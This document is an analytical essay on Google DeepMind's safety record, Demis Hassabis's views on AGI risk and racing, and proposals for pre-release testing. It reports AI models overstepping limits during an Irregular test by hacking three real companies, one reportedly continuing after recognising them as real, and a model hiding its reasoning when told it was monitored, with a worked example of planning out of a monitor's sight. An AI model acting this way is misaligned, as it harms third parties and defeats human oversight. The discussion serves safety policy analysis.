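In May 2026, the security firm Irregular tested a Gemini model's hacking abilities on a fictional company. The model mistakenly had internet access and entered the systems of three real companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the incident to human error in setting up the test.

Google did not announce the incident. It confirmed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and said that it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. This was four months after the test and about seven weeks after Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July.

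Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had mistaken the companies' websites for part of the test. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases, and that there was no need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* added that Google had made sure the three companies knew, reported no harm to them and didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment.

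Google says the model stopped when it detected its mistake, which would be a good sign, but no other source supports this. The claim about safety checks is less convincing, because the model had already got into three companies by the time it stopped. If Google first heard of this from Irregular in late July, no check had alerted anyone at Google for about two months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed similar cases linked to Irregular's tests. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack. Anthropic's case was more serious than Google's in one respect, because Claude continued after identifying the companies it had reached as real. Irregular said the same problem caused the cases at the different laboratories and that it had since fixed all known issues on its side.

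The incident is poor evidence that competition made Google test too little, because the fault occurred during a test by an outside firm, the kind of testing GDM's critics had been asking for. It does show that several rivals relied on the same contractor, so a single fault could affect them all.

Google's silence afterwards is stronger evidence of its priorities. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, at about the time Irregular was notifying the laboratories. Google had a commercial reason to keep quiet, since it was struggling to catch up that summer and a story about Gemini breaking into companies would have made that harder. But Anthropic also risked losing customers. Google may have thought the incident too minor to announce, and nothing in the Frontier Safety Framework required it to publish an incident like this one. The latest index doesn't cover the case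 because the institute stopped collecting evidence more than three months before Google confirmed it.

In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology policy, concluded from such incidents that competition was so hard that companies "are not investing enough time and resources really to test their models", NDTV reported. She was speaking to reporters as she arrived at an AI conference in Dublin, where Hassabis also spoke about the incidents.

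Virkkunen argued plainly against the race but offered no evidence. She hedged her claim with "seems", gave no testing times and was speaking of all the companies, not specifically Google. As a regulator, she also has an interest in showing that companies need regulating.

She may be able to find out, however. The European Commission gained new powers under the EU's AI Act in August 2026, and Virkkunen said the EU had asked every major AI company what safety and security measures it has. If the EU also asks how many days testers had with each finished Gemini model, it could compare testing times for models released when Google was ahead and when it was behind.

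## What Demis Hassabis says about AGI risk

Demis Hassabis spoke at the same Dublin conference as Virkkunen. He was warning about powerful AI before Google began competing over chatbots, and from April 2023 to August 2026 he ran GDM, which could have acted on his warnings. He also blames competition for some of the danger, so his statements are evidence about that competition as well as a standard for judging GDM.

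### From "not moving fast" to a conditional pause

In an interview that TIME published in January 2023, a few weeks after Google declared a code red, Hassabis said he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things" with technology this powerful. That May, a month after Alphabet put him in charge of GDM, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed it, and all three competing laboratories continued to develop the technology.

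In October 2023 Hassabis told the Guardian that governments should take AI risk as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with an expert body like the UN's climate panel, and later adding a joint research centre modelled on CERN (the European physics laboratory) and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hassabis and James Manyika were more optimistic in an article for Fortune (2024). They wrote that human ingenuity would solve the problems "with enough time and care", and that "we have to be both bold and responsible". They didn't explain what Google should do if being bold left too little time for care.

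Hassabis openly worried about the race in April 2025, when he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that racing was great for progress but might tempt some developers to cut corners, including on safety. CBS broadcast the interview four days after Google published the overdue model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August he told the Guardian that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and produced more things like AlphaFold. He believed ChatGPT had removed that option.

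At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he answered, "I think so." In a June conversation published by Stanford GSB (2026), he was still worried about a "race to the bottom" between the top laboratories and asked for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up.

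Hassabis has been fairly consistent over these years. He thinks the danger from AGI is serious and would prefer to go slower, but he wants everyone to slow down together and hasn't offered to slow Google DeepMind down alone.

### The July 2026 essay

Hassabis published his fullest statement, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stopped running GDM day to day. In it, he called the time before AGI arrives a "precious window" for shaping the technology. He described AI developers as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and wrote that progress at the frontier was outpacing anyone's understanding of it. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems, but only if they gave themselves the time and space. "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that," he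 wrote.

As head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis had nothing obvious to gain by conceding that the field, including his own laboratory, was giving itself too little time. But his admission was very general, and he didn't say that any particular Gemini model needed longer testing. He also credited the same competition with speeding up AI's benefits.

His remedy was a new American standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the US government oversees. It would work like this:

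1. The body sets benchmarks. A model that scores above the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.
4. Sharing is voluntary at first. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
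5. If the danger grows, the body can tighten the rules and even coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of the year. He expected that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous hacking abilities, and even more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. He told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him "at a high level", and that the Trump administration had sounded encouraging.

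The voluntary stage looks weak if competition is as intense as Hassabis believes. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index for at most 21 days. If Google alone had delayed the launch by 30 days for a full review, Carbon would never have been in first place. A company would find it easier to hand its model over two days before launch, which "up to 30 days" allows. The mandatory stage fixes this because every rival faces the same month-long delay.

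Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, was delighted. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he recalled asking the US Senate in 2023 to require testing before release. He called the FINRA model excellent, provided that the testing is transparent and independent of both the companies and the government. Independence could be hard to achieve when industry provides most of the funding and initially helps write the tests. To address this, Hassabis proposed a board with independent experts and, later, secret tests that the body would write itself.

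Others thought he had asked for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their replies in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as likely to be catastrophic, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. That is a bit harsh, since a model that failed the mandatory test couldn't be released in the United States. But Soares is partly right, because the tests come before release, so a laboratory could use a dangerous model internally for months, including to build its successor, without the model having to pass them.

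Mowshowitz also noticed that Hassabis was reluctant to name the worst outcome. Hassabis listed cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and losing control of self-improving systems, but he didn't mention extinction, even though he had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. He may have thought the Trump administration would be more receptive to a milder text, and nothing suggests that he has become less worried.

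Google missed its second launch date for Gemini 3.5 Pro that same month, and a company that is behind has the most to gain from a coordinated slowdown. But Hassabis had called for international bodies in 2023 and for a slower pace in January 2026, when Google was doing much better. The US government's sudden order against Anthropic's models in June, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call", is a likelier explanation for the timing. Google could face a similar order, which gives it good reason to prefer fixed rules.

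### Amodei's proposal and the Dublin speech

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow the release of frontier models without pausing their development. Hassabis supported the call, which was consistent with the coordinated slowdown in his essay and came from one of the competitors whose cooperation he had always said he needed.

In Dublin in October, Hassabis described recent security incidents, in which AI models had broken out of their tests, as "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet". He said major incidents could occur within the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the models. He also suggested that developers should probably test new models first in sandboxes with no internet connection.

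NDTV linked Hassabis's remarks to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but an offline sandbox would also have kept Gemini out of real companies' systems during Irregular's test in May.

### A shrinking forecast

Hassabis's predictions for AGI became much more urgent during 2026. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traced some of the changes, and Mint republished the Wall Street Journal interview that contains the latest change.

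| When he said it | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| Earlier in 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | Four years, or sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| July 2026 | "A few short years" | – |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Ten months after his December forecast, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. The December forecast would have put it roughly four to nine years away by then. The early end of his range moved about two years closer and the late end about six, so most of the change came from dropping the slower scenarios. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Journal.

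In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis attributed his May estimate to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach, and he called today's AI agents a practice run for AGI. Tom's Guide added that he had acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public pay attention. That is a reason not to treat his dates as neutral measurements, though it doesn't mean he made them up. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him and is its chief AGI scientist, still puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, although "minimal" may be a lower bar than the one Hassabis uses.

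Expecting AGI soon doesn't determine how fast Google should develop it. Hassabis used his forecast to argue that the world urgently needs common rules, while Brin, in his memo about the "final race to AGI", used much the same belief to ask for 60-hour weeks.

### The independence DeepMind didn't get

Hassabis once tried to solve the problem of commercial pressure by preventing Google from having full control of DeepMind's technology. Sebastian Mallaby (2026) recounts the attempt in *The Infinity Machine*, his biography of Hassabis.

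When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for a ban on military applications and for an ethics and safety board to oversee the use of the technology. The board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters, in an attempt to bring together people worried about AI. A few months later Elon Musk, who hosted the meeting, helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's most important competitor.

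The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep DeepMind close to Google, which funded it, but give independent directors a say in how DeepMind used powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to the change. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis came to rely on his own influence inside Google instead of a formal check on the company.

ChatGPT can't have caused this, since the talks had failed more than a year before it came out. But when the race began, DeepMind had no outside body that could block its decisions, and the remaining safeguard was largely its leaders' judgement.

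The race probably made DeepMind's independence harder to revive, because the laboratory needed a share of Google's chips to stay at the frontier and so had little leverage. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, which was one reason for merging DeepMind with Google Brain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

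GDM's current oversight is internal. In a post on its approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that makes recommendations. Legg may well be a tougher judge than an outside director who meets GDM's researchers twice a year. But he works for Google, and making recommendations does not give the council a veto.

### Why he competes anyway

Hassabis has two reasons for competing in the race, even if he believes it is dangerous. He argues that a careful laboratory has to be at the frontier to influence how the industry behaves, and that one company's restraint achieves little when the others carry on.

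Both parts have some merit. If GDM stopped building frontier models tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic would take its customers and hire many of its researchers, so AGI might arrive only a little later. GDM would lose access to the newest models, which its safety staff need for their experiments. Governments would have less reason to consult Hassabis. His proposal for a standards body reflects this, because the body would develop its first tests in consultation with the "Frontier Labs", and GDM would no longer be one.

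80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* makes the second part of the case from outside the industry, arguing that every week a company holds a model back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first even if all of them would prefer a slowdown. The article notes that OpenAI added a similar idea to its safety framework in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection.

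Whether competing makes the world safer depends on how likely each laboratory is to reach AGI first and how likely a catastrophe is if it does, and nobody knows either. Suppose that three laboratories are equally likely to reach AGI first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if GDM wins and 20% if either of the others does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 16.7% if GDM competes and 20% if it drops out, so on these numbers Hassabis is right to compete.

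But GDM also makes the race faster. If its presence led every laboratory, including itself, to take a fifth more risk, the overall chance would rise from 16.7% to 20%, erasing the benefit. With a larger increase, GDM would do more good by leaving. Hassabis's argument therefore holds only if GDM is clearly more careful than its competitors and has little effect on how fast they go. Outside ratings give little support for the first condition, as GDM has ranked third behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index. On the second, Altman's code red after Gemini 3 suggests that OpenAI reacts to what Google releases.

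One objection is that every competitor can say the same. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they thought they could be more careful. Each group could sincerely believe that the world would be safer with it at the frontier. Their decisions put more laboratories at the frontier, and in Armstrong's model more teams usually mean less safety.

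Competing AI companies can't all be the careful one, and outsiders can't easily tell which one is. An argument that any company can use to justify competing also gives no point at which a company should stop. It would equally justify building a model twice as dangerous, as long as a rival was building one too.

Hassabis doesn't reply to this directly in his July essay, but he indirectly replies that he doesn't want companies to be left to judge their own responsibility. Under mandatory tests, it wouldn't matter whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic was the most responsible, because a dangerous model from any of them would fail. That is a decent answer, but it only works once the tests exist, and until then Google DeepMind is competing under rules he says are inadequate.

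His conditional support for a pause is similarly limited, because it commits him to nothing unless a rival acts. Amodei's proposal in September could have tested that support, but Hassabis no longer decided when Gemini models came out. Google began launching the Gemini 4 family 18 days after the proposal.

### His words and GDM's conduct

Hassabis's essay lists practices that he thinks frontier laboratories should adopt, such as publishing model cards and paying properly for safety research. Together with his other remarks, the list gives us something to check:

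| What Hassabis wanted | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards with technical details | 22 days late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on time for Gemini 3 Pro | GDM under Hassabis |
| Outside testing before release | UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release and Gemini 3 Pro early | GDM under Hassabis |
| Enough resources for safety research | The AGI safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024 | GDM under Hassabis |
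| Reasoning that humans can read | GDM published research on how to monitor it | GDM under Hassabis |
| No military use (a condition of the 2014 sale) | Google agreed to classified use of Gemini by the Pentagon | Google |
| A slower pace | Brin told Gemini staff to "turbocharge" their efforts | Brin |

GDM's record under Hassabis is mixed but has improved. The clearest mismatch between what he says about AGI risk and what GDM did involves Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GDM published its long-term plan for AGI safety on 2 April 2025, the model, then its newest, had been out for eight days without a model card. Different people may have been responsible for the plan and the card, but they all worked for Hassabis. According to Reuters' sources, he had left the management of Gemini to his deputies, so he may not have chosen the delay, but he was still in charge of the lab.

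The AGI safety team's work is the clearest match for what Hassabis says about AGI risk. In the month that he called for urgent action, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "now fully in the midgame" and focusing on getting its methods into production. One would hope for this from a lab whose leader believes AGI is a few years away.

Hassabis contradicted himself on the pace of AI development, or at least spoke differently to different audiences. In February 2026, a few weeks after saying at Davos that slower would be better, he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that Google had needed to revive the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier and take "calculated risks". "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said. He also praised Brin for being "in the weeds, programming".

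Hassabis can consistently want the whole industry to slow down and still want his own company to win if it doesn't. He also said that Google was trying to be thoughtful and rigorous about what it shipped. But his staff were also hearing the message about winning from Pichai and Brin, and it came with deadlines that his wish for a slower industry did not extend.

It would be unfair to hold Hassabis responsible for everything Google did. He didn't run Google during the code red or launch Bard, and he had no power to stop Brin from writing to Google DeepMind's staff. Pichai was his superior and could overrule him, and the agreement with the Pentagon was Google's.

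The change on military use is harder to attribute to other people, though. Hassabis had made a ban on it a condition of selling DeepMind, and Mowshowitz calls what followed a cautionary tale. Yet in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the article that justified dropping Google's pledge on weapons. He may have changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, or he may have lost an argument and defended the result. Either way, relying on influence from inside the company did not preserve the ban.

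The Pentagon contract is a poor test of how Hassabis would handle a dangerous model, since it raises questions of politics and conscience as well as safety. But the same weakness applies, because his influence depends on keeping the job that provides it. When he became chair in August, he gave up the authority that had partly made up for the missing board. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported the move alongside his belief that humanity is in "the foothills of the singularity", which makes it an odd time to give up that authority. In October he defined winning as helping humanity "steward AGI into the world safely and securely", and called it the most important thing he could do in the next few years.

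### Legg and the DeepMind Institute

Six weeks after the change of leadership, Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Hassabis, Legg and Manyika are its directors, and Legg is also its managing editor, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Manyika said the only AI race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right.

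Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) relayed the interview. Legg called Amodei's proposal for slower releases "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but thought people still had to work out how to do it. He also rejected claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had already arrived. He thought it wasn't clear that OpenAI's latest model met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

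His position is close to Hassabis's, and it isn't new. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), he said that a technology this powerful "can and should be regulated". The US government was moving away from regulation at the time, so he wasn't simply repeating what politicians wanted to hear.

Legg's rule that "safety must keep up with capability" sounds like a condition for going ahead, but applying it requires some measure of when safety has fallen behind. The Frontier Safety Framework provides one for particular dangers, through its thresholds and safety cases. Hassabis, GDM's chair, had already written in July that progress was outpacing understanding. If this is what Legg means by capability getting ahead, Hassabis believed it had happened two months before Legg said it must not happen.

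Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan were more specific in *The case for reasoning transparency*, one of the DeepMind Institute's first essays. They want AI models to keep writing out their reasoning in a form that people can check for scheming and deception. According to 凤凰网, they saw a worrying decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve it.

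80,000 Hours described a related problem with Astra. When testers told the model that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Shah and Dragan don't think the decline is inevitable. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* summarised two remedies from their essay. Regulators and developers could limit a model's "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computing it can do without leaving a readable trace. Alternatively, a developer that wants to use a less transparent design could be required to show that people can monitor it just as well.

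Suppose a model has 100 layers and passes through them once for each word it writes. If the information it needs for the next stage of its reasoning has to go through the text, it can do only about 100 steps in a row out of sight. A different design might send its internal state back through the layers 1,000 times before it writes anything. It could then do 100,000 steps out of sight, which is easily enough to form a plan that no monitor would see.

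If the second design is also 20% cheaper to run, a company that refuses it has to charge more or earn less, unless a limit applies to everyone. This example applies Hassabis's argument for a standards body to a specific safeguard and a specific way competition could destroy it. He had included readable reasoning among the practices the body should check.

The essay is probably the most useful public account by GDM's own safety experts of how competition could harm frontier safety. Criticising a rival's model suited their employer, but Shah's team had worked on the problem for some time, so the concern wasn't invented to embarrass OpenAI. They described an incentive and did not report that GDM had given in to it. The institute states that its essays are not Google's official view, so this one does not commit Google to keeping Gemini's reasoning readable if a faster design comes along.
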